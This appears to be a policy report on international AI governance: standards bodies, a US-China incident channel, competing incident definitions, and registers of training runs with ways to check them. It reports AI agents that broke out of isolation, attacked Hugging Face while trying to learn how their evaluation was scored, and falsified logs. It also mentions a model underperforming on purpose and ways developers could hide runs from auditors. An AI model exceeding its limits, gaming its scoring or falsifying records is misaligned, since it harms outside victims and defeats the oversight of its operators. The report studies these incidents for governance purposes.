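ISO's rules also allow a shorter route. A committee that accepts a text's content but doesn't think it mature enough for a full standard can publish it as a technical specification, which skips the enquiry stage. Cihon and Fort both suggest writing a text elsewhere and then transferring it to an international body. The European adoption of 42001 shows how much time this can save, but only after others have spent years reaching agreement.

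### Do companies control the result?

Companies can afford to send experts to years of meetings, but few charities or universities can. Fort warns that national standards bodies often know little about AI and are supposed to represent the interested parties at home, so the best-prepared companies may shape a country's position. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory reported in January 2025 that more than half of JTC 21's members came from companies or consultancies. ISO also charges 225 Swiss francs for a copy of its 42001 standard.

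Company engineers know things that a committee needs, and only countries vote at ISO, so a large company has no more votes than a small one. SC 42 also gives access to groups such as Consumers International and the European Trade Union Confederation, although they can't vote either. Fort proposes that safety institutes advise the national bodies on behalf of the public. That seems sensible where the institute is independent and well staffed, but it would bring in the political rivalry that worries Brookings.

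In 2019, Cihon was concerned that the leading AI laboratories worried about severe risks were missing from standards committees, which left the people writing the standards with little experience of the most advanced systems. A committee full of companies that use ordinary AI may write sensible rules for ordinary systems but overlook a model that can attack a hospital's network. A committee's makeup therefore matters as much as the number of company employees on it.

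### Can a standard set a limit?

The most serious weakness of the current ISO standards is that a company can follow all of them and still have a very dangerous model. Their defenders can reply that a standard should reflect settled science, and that tests of dangerous capabilities are not yet settled. Fort uses a similar criterion, which she calls maturity. Lane (2026), in *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report for NIST, repeats the agency's finding that relatively few of SC 42's projects concern measurement. She adds that there is no shared method for checking whether AI standards achieve their aims. Nobody can therefore show whether companies with a 42001 certificate have safer models.

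Other industries have standards with numerical limits. IEC 61508, which engineers use for the safety of electronic control systems, defines four levels of reliability. At the third level, a system in continuous use may fail dangerously at most once in 10 million hours on average, and at the fourth at most once in 100 million. Engineers could agree on these figures because they can estimate failure rates from tests and experience. The standard doesn't specify which level a particular machine needs, because that depends on how much risk the company or its regulator will tolerate.

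The same division of work could suit frontier AI. A standards body could define a test and several levels of result, and governments could decide what a developer must do at each level. This would give the EU's Code of Practice and the American state laws the common scale they lack, without requiring Chinese and American experts to agree on regulation. It would first need good tests, and then governments willing to set requirements for each level.

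A standard for counting training computation could come sooner. It would specify whether to include discarded attempts in reinforcement learning and how to treat a small model trained on a larger one's answers. The EU and the three American states could all cite it without changing their thresholds. Companies would have a reason to help, because they want to know in advance whether a law applies to them. Members could agree on a counting method without agreeing on how dangerous any model is. If SC 42 approved the project in January 2027 and took as long as it did on 42001, the standard would appear in March 2030. It would be better to start with a technical specification or a text that a smaller group had already written.

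## What have the United States and China agreed to tell each other?

The United States and China have agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they haven't published any rule on which incidents count. They have also started a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. As published, neither commitment mentions training runs or test results. A warning needs less preparation than a technical standard, because a government can report that an AI agent has broken into a hospital's network without first agreeing on how to measure the agent's skill. But the government has to know about the break-in, and in both countries a private company may find out first.

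### From Geneva to Shenzhen

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House's National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, which concentrated on safety and national security. The Chinese side treated the talks more as a way to steady the whole relationship, much like earlier talks on climate. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to US restrictions on technology. World Journal, a Chinese-language newspaper in the United States, notes that the two governments held no second round.

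Six months later, Presidents Biden and Xi made a narrower commitment in Lima. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* quotes the White House statement that they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The official Chinese summary made the same point. The statement covers only one military decision, and neither government offered the other a way to check compliance.

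President Trump revived the talks when he visited Beijing in May 2026. Days later, China's foreign ministry said the two leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue, according to Global Times' *Chinese, US leaders agree to launch intergovernmental AI dialogue*. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described a more specific aim of keeping the most advanced models away from non-state actors. By then trade negotiators were coordinating AI issues for both governments, according to a Reuters report cited by Fudan University in Shanghai. The university therefore expected the talks to lean towards trade questions such as export controls.

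Trump and Xi agreed to set up the incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet, which announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" (super intelligence), a further exchange by November and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". China's foreign ministry listed the same three things in its eight-point account, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*. But the White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while the Chinese ministry said only that it respected the American wording.

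Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. China published an account that included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and the next day Bessent told CNBC about an agreement on military AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contained that agreement.

| Meeting | What both governments published | What only one side said |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | They had discussed AI risks | Each side's complaints about the other |
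| Lima, November 2024 | Humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Nothing of note on AI |
| Beijing, May 2026 | No common text on AI | China: a government dialogue will begin. Bessent: it should keep advanced models from non-state actors |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue, another exchange by November and an incident channel | United States: the leaders agreed on the term "super intelligence" |
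| Shenzhen, November 2026 | No common text on military AI | China: AI should stay under human control. Bessent: humans must take part in military decisions |

Bessent gave two versions of the military agreement. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", but also that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck by itself would violate the first version but perhaps not the second, because such a small attack is unlikely to count as a major operation. The Chinese account doesn't directly support either version. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Xi told Trump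 they should "ensure that AI remains under human control". This is only a proposal, and it doesn't mention weapons. The two men may have agreed on more in private, but other governments can't rely on an agreement that only one side has described.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Accounts of the Shenzhen summit describe the leaders' conversation about AI but no separate meeting between officials. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the "next exchange" might mean the leaders' meeting itself. If so, both governments kept to the timetable without doing much of the technical work. They had another opportunity at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

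### What the channel still lacks

The White House fact sheet doesn't specify how the channel will work, which agencies will run it or which incidents should trigger its use, as Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) points out. Berkowitz noted that it was also unclear what each side would tell the other.

Experts who spoke to VOA expected different incidents to trigger a report. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group thought a likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If an agent entered a Chinese university's server, read a few files and left, the United States would have to report it under Triolo's trigger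 but not under Chan's. Chan's higher threshold would produce fewer awkward messages, but officials might first use the channel during a disaster, without having practised on anything smaller.

Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguished deliberate attacks from accidents and unexpected behaviour during research. Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed both uncontrolled agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. A government would probably find it easier to report a criminal gang that had misused a model than a mistake by one of its own leading companies, and it would almost certainly not report an attack by its own intelligence service.

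The channel also needs people who can assess its messages. Triolo thought both sides would need dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing safety institutes or new regulatory bodies. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action, the leaders' support will produce "a channel rather than a process". Trade negotiators can agree to open a line, but they are poorly placed to judge quickly whether server records show a runaway agent or an ordinary hacker. The US institute, which could help them, had no permanent leader in November.

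A useful first message could be short. It would include the affected system, the time of the break-in, the network addresses the agent used, whether the agent was still active, and whom to call.

Neither government has published what the recipient must do after it gets a message. It might have to acknowledge the message within an hour, preserve evidence or keep the details secret. Sisson thought both leaders should hear quickly about an incident that affected nuclear command systems. For smaller incidents, officials could use Liu Chong's idea of graded levels of response to decide when a phone call is enough.

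### One breach under three definitions

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share models, while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. The research organisation METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the evaluation was scored. According to VOA, they also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

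Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Governments already have several definitions they could apply to such a case, and these lead to different answers.

The broadest definition comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a voluntary guide that NIST, the US standards agency, published in October with the National Security Agency and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. An "SI control incident" occurs when agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits or oversight their operator has imposed, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. The Hugging Face breach clearly qualifies, because OpenAI had asked the agents to hack only within the evaluation. The unauthorised message board might well have qualified even before the agents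 did anything to Hugging Face.

The EU's Code of Practice uses the AI Act's definition of a serious incident, which is based on results: deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The code's reporting deadlines also cover serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. The Hugging Face attack would probably count as one, though OpenAI might invoke the Act's exclusion for models still in research.

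California's SB 53 has the narrowest definition. Most of its categories of "critical safety incident" require death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and the breach caused none of these. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke deception and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The falsified logs might qualify. But if the agents altered only Hugging Face's logs, a lawyer could argue that they deceived the victim rather than their developer, OpenAI.

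The dates in the table assume that OpenAI became aware of its agents' role on 20 July.

| Possible trigger | Does the Hugging Face breach count? | First report to a public authority |
|---|---|---|
| SI control incident | Yes | Voluntary |
| EU serious incident | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach | Within 5 days, by 25 July |
| SB 53 critical safety incident | Only if the clause on deception applies | Within 15 days, by 4 August |
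| Triolo's unauthorised access | Yes | Not yet defined |
| Chan's serious physical or economic harm | Probably not | Not yet defined |

The NIST definition is the most useful for catching problems early, but it is too broad for messages between the United States and China. It could cover an agent that made a significant unauthorised payment inside its own company's accounts. NIST, NSA and CISA recognise that control incidents vary in severity, and they list a scoring system as future work. The two governments would need that system, or a simpler one, to decide which incidents to report to each other.

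The definition is also too narrow because it excludes actions that an operator or attacker directs an agent to take, including through instructions hidden in a web page. If a gang used a model to shut down a Chinese hospital, the attack would not count as an SI control incident, even though Bessent's list of risks included attacks of that kind.

A reasonable compromise would require each government to report any AI agent that entered a computer system in the other country without being instructed to, however small the damage, and any AI-assisted attack from its own territory that threatened serious harm in the other country. The first requirement depends on where the affected computer is, which investigators can usually establish faster than they can estimate losses. This rule would not have automatically required the United States to report the Hugging Face breach. But Chinese developers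 also distribute their models through the platform, so the United States would have had to notify China if the agents had entered a computer there or if an attack through the platform had threatened serious harm there.

### Companies have to report first

Governments can use an incident channel to warn each other only about incidents they know of. Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other.

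An instant line between two capitals would not have shortened the delays in two incidents in 2026, because a government can't pass on a warning until it learns of the incident itself. OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack on Hugging Face began. In the Medicare case, nearly three months passed between the break-in and the company's first email to the Australian government.

In early October, President Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. On 9 October the Force demanded that AI companies disclose security incidents. It is unclear what penalty a company would face for refusing, and a White House demand is much weaker than a law with deadlines and fines. It is also unclear what counts as a "security incident". NIST, NSA and CISA explain that an agent can escape its operator's control without causing a cybersecurity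 incident, for instance by moving a machine in a way nobody authorised.

Their voluntary guide advises companies to decide in advance how they will score an incident's severity, to rehearse their response, and to open a channel for outsiders to report problems. One of its ten practices is to notify the government. Some state laws go further. From January 2027, New York's law will require large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office within 72 hours. Someone would still have to pass the report to the federal government, which would then decide whether to tell China.

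China's general rules for cyber incidents require faster reporting. Since November 2025, network operators have had to report significant incidents to the authorities within four hours in most cases, and within one hour if they run critical infrastructure. These rules mainly concern damage to the operator's own network. If a Chinese laboratory's AI agent attacked an American website, the laboratory's own network might still be working normally, so the laboratory could argue that it had no incident to report. Both countries would therefore need to require developers to report damage caused by their agents.

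Even before those duties exist, governments could use a channel to ask each other questions. Hugging Face knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. If the victim had been a Chinese platform, Beijing could have sent Washington the network addresses and asked whether an American company was running agents from them. Washington could then have asked a handful of laboratories. Victims often have evidence that developers lack, so the agreement should cover requests for information as well as warnings.

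### What Cold War rivals told each other

Many commentators compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, as Berkowitz reported. The hotline, set up in 1963, connected leaders in a crisis. Two later arrangements for routine notices are probably better models.

In the 1960s American and Soviet warships often followed each other at close range, and in May 1967 a US destroyer collided with Soviet ships two days in a row. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required both navies to keep clear of each other's formations, signal their intentions and avoid simulated attacks. They also had to announce activities that endangered ships or aircraft, usually three to five days in advance, and exchange information about collisions through naval attachés. Officers met every year to review what had gone wrong. The agreement did not limit how many ships either side could build.

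In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, one in each capital, whose staff exchanged written messages in fixed formats. A 1988 agreement required each side to give at least 24 hours' notice of a long-range missile launch, including the planned date, the launch area and the expected landing area. The notice didn't include anything about the missile's design. It kept the other side from mistaking a test for an attack, which benefited the sender as much as the recipient.

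An AI notice could work similarly. Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into a Chinese power company while looking for data. Chinese investigators trace the traffic to the United States and may suspect the National Security Agency. The US government would have good reason to explain quickly that the intruder was a commercial model and that the company had stopped it. It could do so without disclosing the model's size, its training data or the flaw in its safeguards.

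### Does the comparison hold?

The comparison with missile launch notices is weakest on verification. The Soviet Union could detect an American missile launch with its own early-warning systems and check it against the notice. China cannot independently observe an American laboratory in this way. If the United States said that an AI agent had acted without instructions, China could confirm the network traffic but not the agent's orders. A government could even use that explanation as cover for an ordinary espionage operation. The developer's logs would help, but they might expose trade secrets, and a suspicious recipient could think they were false.

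Another difference is that navies and missile forces obey their governments, which know about a launch before it happens. An AI company may discover an incident days after it happens, and its government would learn of it even later. Both sides also tested missiles during the Cold War, so the test notices they exchanged were fairly balanced. If American companies run more of the most capable agents, the United States might have to send more notices than it receives, which would make the arrangement harder to defend at home.

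The two countries' military channels give further reason for caution. They have had an agreement on maritime and air safety since 1998. China suspended meetings under it in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The meetings resumed in April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. China also suspended a military hotline after the visit, and UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication* reports that the two sides made little use of it even after agreeing in November 2023 to restore it. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Chinese defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

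An AI channel could fail in the same way if either government treats it as a favour it can withdraw during a dispute. American and Soviet naval officers kept up most of their yearly reviews through serious political disputes, partly because both navies wanted to avoid collisions. This suggests that an AI channel may survive a crisis better if it is built on routine work by specialists than if it depends on leaders' goodwill.

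Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports that the Chinese and US militaries held a fourth meeting on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and reviewed their rules for encounters at sea later that month. They have also agreed to finish a memorandum on military crisis communication. An AI channel could borrow working methods from these talks, but it should probably have different staff, because most of the AI incidents known so far began in companies.

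### Is this as far as cooperation can go?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States leads in AI, but China is near enough to believe it can catch up, so neither wants to give much away. President Trump's remarks support this view. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes him as saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other".

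The autumn's trade disputes also support McGuire's view. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. China threatened to retaliate, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. The trade truce runs out on 10 January. Since trade negotiators also handle AI, a dispute over chips could easily delay the talks.

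But Bessent has described a wider agenda. In a speech on 10 November, he said the two sides expected to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). After the summit, Trump said the two countries could work together on safeguards, but added that "whoever wins SI wins" (Global Times, *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties*, 2026). Cui Fan, an economist in Beijing, thought Washington wanted to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage.

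These positions are easier to reconcile than they look, because some testing practices can help both countries without reducing the American lead. If a Chinese laboratory learns to keep agents inside a test environment, American hospitals and companies are safer too. But methods for drawing dangerous abilities out of a model could help China build a better cyberweapon. The United States could withhold those methods and still share the practices that help both countries, much of which is already public. For example, anyone in China can read the October guide from NIST, NSA and CISA, which advises developers to limit communication between agents and route the agents' network access through a monitored gateway.

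McGuire is probably right about test results and unreleased models, which the United States has hesitated to share even with Britain. His view is less convincing for definitions and containment. Officials could begin by comparing the NIST definition of a control incident with the passage in TC260's framework about agents that break into other systems while pursuing a legitimate task, since the two already describe much the same behaviour. Sam Bresnick of CSET also thought a conversation about risks was the easiest place to start, and Sisson told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for more.

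The next practical step would be an exercise in which the two governments take a past case, such as the Hugging Face breach, pretend the victim was in the other country, and send each other the messages they would want to receive. This would expose missing contacts and unclear terms with little effort, and neither side would have to reveal anything new about its models. Notices about training runs would be harder to request, because the United States would have to tell its main competitor about work in which nothing had gone wrong.

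## How would an international register of training runs work, and could it be checked?

No international register of training runs exists as of late 2026. The closest equivalent is the notifications that the European Commission receives, which cover only models that developers intend to put on the EU market. Governments could start a simple register with existing offices and forms, and could check roughly whether a developer has described a declared run truthfully. It is much harder to show that nobody is hiding a run, and the most reliable methods are not ready.

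The Paris Call of November 2026 doesn't mention registering training runs (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). Nine governments and nine companies signed it, but the United States and China did not. The signatories agreed to explore whether a "cooperation mechanism" would help them share incident reports.

### Runs, models, chips or incidents?

Scientists have asked for registration since at least March 2024, when participants in the Beijing meeting that produced the IDAIS red lines also called on countries to register models and training runs above certain thresholds within their own borders. That September they proposed adding an international body, which Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* describes as making sure states adopt a few minimum measures, including model registration. National authorities would keep the registers and agree with each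 other on warning signs, such as a model's ability to copy itself, according to the New York Times reporter Meaghan Tobin. Scientists from both the United States and China signed the September statement, so registration has some expert support in both countries.

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more detailed design, in which national registers follow international standards. Developers would register a model before deploying it, then confirm or correct the entry twice a year. The entry would cover the model's size, architecture, data, training computation and hardware, along with test results and the developer's security measures. Companies that failed to register a model would face a penalty set as a percentage of their annual turnover. Developers' customers would also have to check that any frontier model they used was registered, which would give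 developers a commercial reason to comply.

That pressure doesn't affect a developer whose model has no customers. Because the duty to register begins at deployment, a developer could train a model and use it internally for months without registering it. Under this rule, OpenAI might never have had to register the model that broke into Medicare.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, starts earlier, with a duty to notify the government before a frontier run. This could later become a duty to submit a risk assessment, and eventually to get approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), would harmonise and monitor the national systems. It would grow out of joint tests by the safety institutes and might in time inspect data centres. Belfield expected such institutions to take years or decades to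 build. Two years later, the Network still doesn't monitor compliance.

Belfield would support the agency with an agreement on advanced chips, which would need its own register. The register would record each chip's identity number and owner. Buyer and seller should both confirm a sale, because otherwise a seller could claim to have sold chips that it still had. The register would also have to cover large rentals, since many developers train on chips owned by cloud companies. It would show who could carry out a large run, but not whether they were doing so.

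The latest proposal is an open letter of 13 October 2026 from around 400 scientists (counts vary, and dpa-AFX's *AI Experts Want AI Models Cut Off From Internet* gives 463), including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It calls for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious security incidents. Developers would at first "air gap" any model capable of cyberattacks, cutting it off from outside networks. The body would then work out safer ways to give models internet access. Developers would have to report containment failures to the body, and the reports would eventually become public. The letter has no legal force and doesn't create the body, as Arab48 points out.

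Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. The letter also attributes some breaches to lapses in standard cybersecurity. Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed, compared the registry to air accident investigations, from which the whole industry learns. Most of those investigations concern engineering and human error, so LeCun's argument is hardly an objection to recording AI incidents. Walsh added that countries could cooperate on reporting without adopting the same regulations.

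The Medicare case shows how much depends on what the register records.

| What the register records | When the entry is due | Would it have covered the Medicare model? |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Before or during training | Yes, if the run was above the threshold |
| Models | Before deployment | Probably not |
| Chips and their owners | At each sale or large rental | Only the hardware |
| Incidents | After a containment failure | Yes, but only after the break-in |

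A register of runs could also make incident reports faster and clearer if each run had a code that investigators could quote.

### One run, three kinds of register

States could exchange entries from national registers, give the entries to an international body, or lock them until an agreed event occurs. The smaller example run described earlier, which uses 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, shows how these options differ. An American developer plans to run it for 90 days from 1 March 2027, and the states have agreed to register runs above 10^25 FLOP.

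States first have to decide when a developer must register a training run. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, compare six possible moments. When a company plans its infrastructure, 3 to 12 months ahead, it knows the most computation it could use but little about the model. At the end of training it knows everything, but the notice comes too late to prevent anything. Erben and colleagues prefer the point at which the company commits its computers to the run, a few days to two weeks before training starts. By then it has finished its trial experiments and can state the number and type of chips, the expected efficiency, and the shortest and longest likely duration.

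| Stage | National registers | International body | Sealed entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration, late February | The developer files with a US office, which sends agreed fields to its partners | The US office passes the entry to the body, which checks it for gaps | The developer locks the entry and deposits it; other states see a code and a date |
| Change of plan in April | The US office updates the entry and tells its partners | The body asks why the run has grown | The developer deposits a second locked entry |
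| The model breaks into an Australian hospital in May | Australia asks the US office about the run | Australia asks the body, which already has the entry | Trustees open the entry if the break-in meets the agreed condition |
| Closure, June | The US office records the final computation and what became of the model | The body compares the final figure with the declaration | The developer deposits a final entry, which stays locked until an agreed date |

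The register should keep a record of the model after the entry for its training run is closed, because it matters to other states whether the developer releases the model, keeps it for internal use, deletes it or trains it further. The twice-yearly check from *AI Model Registries* would work well here, but it would continue for as long as the model existed, whether or not anyone outside the company could use it. Some companies may also switch from separate training runs to updating a model continuously. Erben and colleagues suggest that such a company notify the authority when it commits to a programme that it expects to cross the threshold within a set period.

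National registers are the quickest to start, because each government keeps control of what it sends abroad. But Australia would depend on the US office to ask the right questions and pass on the answers. If the list showed no run at a particular data centre, Australia couldn't tell whether there had been no run, the developer had failed to report one, or the US had left it out.

An international body could apply one counting method to every entry and notice when two countries described similar runs differently. Its staff could also build expertise that small countries lack. But a single office with details of the world's largest training runs would be a very attractive target for spies. The United States, which has hesitated to let Britain test its new models, is unlikely to send that information to an international office soon.

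Sealed entries are meant to solve the secrecy problem with cryptography. The developer runs its entry, together with a long random number, through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters. Other states keep the string. They can't work out the entry from it, and the developer can't later produce a different entry that matches it. The developer also deposits an encrypted copy of the entry and divides the key among, say, five trustees, any three of whom can together open the copy if the developer refuses to. Researchers at Princeton have proposed a similar escrow for declarations about nuclear weapons.

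The cryptography is well understood, but the politics are harder because states would have to choose trustees whom both Washington and Beijing accept and define the event that lets the trustees open an entry. While an entry is sealed, nobody can check it, and governments can't use it to prepare for a new model. Its main value is as evidence. If a developer had declared a cluster of 12,000 chips and investigators later found 40,000, the entry would prove that the developer had made a false declaration before the run began.

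Allies could combine these designs by exchanging the name, approximate size and dates of each training run through national registers, and locking the location and technical details. That seems the most realistic way to begin, because it needs no new organisation and exposes little if someone steals the list.

### Has the developer described the run truthfully?

Nuclear inspectors distinguish between a correct declaration, in which the declared material is what the state says it is, and a complete one, which means the state has no undeclared material. Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected the material that Iraq had declared but missed its secret weapons programme. A register of training runs could fail in the same way if its entries were accurate but it omitted an important run.

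Correctness is the easier of the two. Erben and colleagues would have the regulator compare several estimates of the same run. For the example run, the number of parameters and tokens gives 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The developer also reports that it used about 11,600 chips for 90 days (7.8 × 10^6 seconds). If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second, roughly the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, and achieves 40% of that, the hardware estimate is:

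11,600 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Electricity use provides a third estimate. If each chip, with its share of cooling and other equipment, draws 1.4 kilowatts, the run uses about 35 gigawatt-hours. To understate the run's size, a developer would have to falsify all of these figures consistently.

The developer may find it easier to cheat by understating how efficiently its chips ran. Suppose the run used 38,600 chips and 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer could report the chips, dates and electricity honestly but claim that the chips achieved only 12% of their rated speed, which would lower the hardware estimate to 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It would still have to invent a smaller model or dataset to match, and 12% is low enough to look suspicious. The regulator could catch this by asking for the expected efficiency before the run, as Erben and colleagues recommend, and comparing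 it with the company's earlier experiments.

Honest estimates can also differ by a factor of two, depending on whether they are based on parameters or hardware, so Erben and colleagues treat only a gap of more than tenfold as implausible in itself. The false figure in the example is too low by a factor of 3.3, which is between these limits. A regulator could justify asking more questions, but could not justify accusing the company of fraud on that evidence alone. The European Commission can already make this comparison because it has the power to demand the documents, but all of the figures come from the company being checked.

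Cloud companies can supply independent figures on the size of a training run. Amazon, Microsoft and Google already record how many chips a customer rents, how the chips are connected and for how long, because they need this for billing. These records give an upper limit on the size of a run without showing what the model learned. They are less convincing when the developer owns the data centre or belongs to the same company as the cloud provider. The EU also has a jurisdiction problem, since about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest a voluntary version, in which a developer asks its provider for the records and submits them as proof.

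A model's test scores offer a further, rough check, because larger runs usually produce better scores. A model that the developer says took 10^24 FLOP, but that performs like one trained with 10^26, deserves scrutiny. The developer's figure may still be correct, since efficient methods and distillation can produce a strong model with little computation. A developer could also make a model perform badly on purpose to hide a large run. Scores are therefore more useful for choosing which entries to examine than for proving that an entry is false.

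### Is anyone hiding a run?

To look for hidden runs, an inspector has to start from the hardware. Take a company with 100,000 chips of the same kind, again working at 40% of their rated speed for 90 days:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (7.8 × 10^6) ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP

The declared run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP accounts for about 12% of the total. The remaining 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP would be enough for two hidden runs of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP each. The total is also uncertain, because chips of this kind can perform roughly twice as many operations per second if the developer calculates with less precise numbers.

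The other 88% usually has an ordinary explanation, such as serving customers, running small experiments or repairing machines. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) gives an example disclosure in which 64% of a company's computation goes to research that improves its models' capabilities, 19% serves customers and 7% is idle. If the company with 100,000 chips divided its work that way, its capability research would use about 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and the declared run would account for less than a fifth of that. A register of large runs can't show whether the rest of that research consisted of hundreds of experiments below the threshold or one large run above it.

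Dean and Larsen would therefore have companies account for all their computation. Each company would log the person or account responsible for each job, the type of chip, the time and the number of chip-hours. It would sort the jobs into categories and might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects it had classed as harmless. An outside auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen designed the system to verify a slowdown in AI development, but it would also produce the evidence a register needs.

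They admit that the basic version would not withstand a determined cheat, but argue that further measures could limit the error to about 6%. This is their own estimate, and no auditor has yet confirmed it at a frontier company. Even if it is right, 6% of the example capacity is 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, enough to hide a run above the EU's threshold. To hide a run of 10^26 FLOP, the company would need about 16 months, or more chips. Audits of this quality would make a large secret run slow and inconvenient, but not impossible.

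An audit of the logs covers only the computers that the auditor knows about. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) treats finding other computers as a separate task, because a company could give auditors perfect records for one set of data centres and train a model in another. A chip register would help. If Nvidia had sold a company 130,000 chips and the auditor could find only 100,000, the company would have to account for the rest. The register would be weakest for chips sold before it began, smuggled chips, and chips that China makes itself.

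Cloud companies could report large customers to the authorities, much as banks check clients' identities to prevent money laundering. Biden's revoked executive order required a basic version of this for foreign customers. Governments can also map data centres from public announcements, electricity use and satellite images. A site with 100,000 chips would draw about 140 megawatts under the earlier assumption, which is hard to conceal, but a satellite can't show what the chips are computing.

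Employees may know more than these sources reveal. A secret frontier run would involve engineers, managers and data-centre staff, and one of them might object. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and the governments that signed the Paris Call promised confidential channels for such reports. Whistleblower reports cost governments little and can expose false or missing entries, but no government can count on someone coming forward, especially in a country that would treat the disclosure as a state crime.

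#### Training disguised as inference

A company could hide a training run by calling it inference, the everyday work of answering users' questions. Training usually looks different, because thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange updates, while a much smaller group can answer a question by itself. An inspector could check the company's account against its network traffic and number of paying customers. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by researchers who want a long pause in training, argues that a small model training on a single computer may be undetectable. However, someone training a model far larger than any today would have to pass off hundreds of thousands of chips as an inference business for months or years.

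This argument is convincing for pre-training but weaker for reinforcement learning, where the chips run the model's attempts at tasks as inference. Those attempts become part of training only when the developer uses them to adjust the model. Dean and Larsen's log would therefore record whether the output of some inference jobs feeds into training. An auditor would need to follow the data from one job to the next, because chip activity alone would not show the connection.

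Different hardware could remove much of the doubt. Under the pause proposal, manufacturers would switch to chips that run existing models efficiently but can't practically train new ones. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and one of the researchers behind the proposal, explains in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that such a chip would restrict certain operations that training needs. If 60,000 of the company's 100,000 chips were of this kind, an inspector would have to account for only the other 40,000. But the world already has a vast stock of chips that can do both, and companies would have to replace them first.

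#### Training spread over many sites

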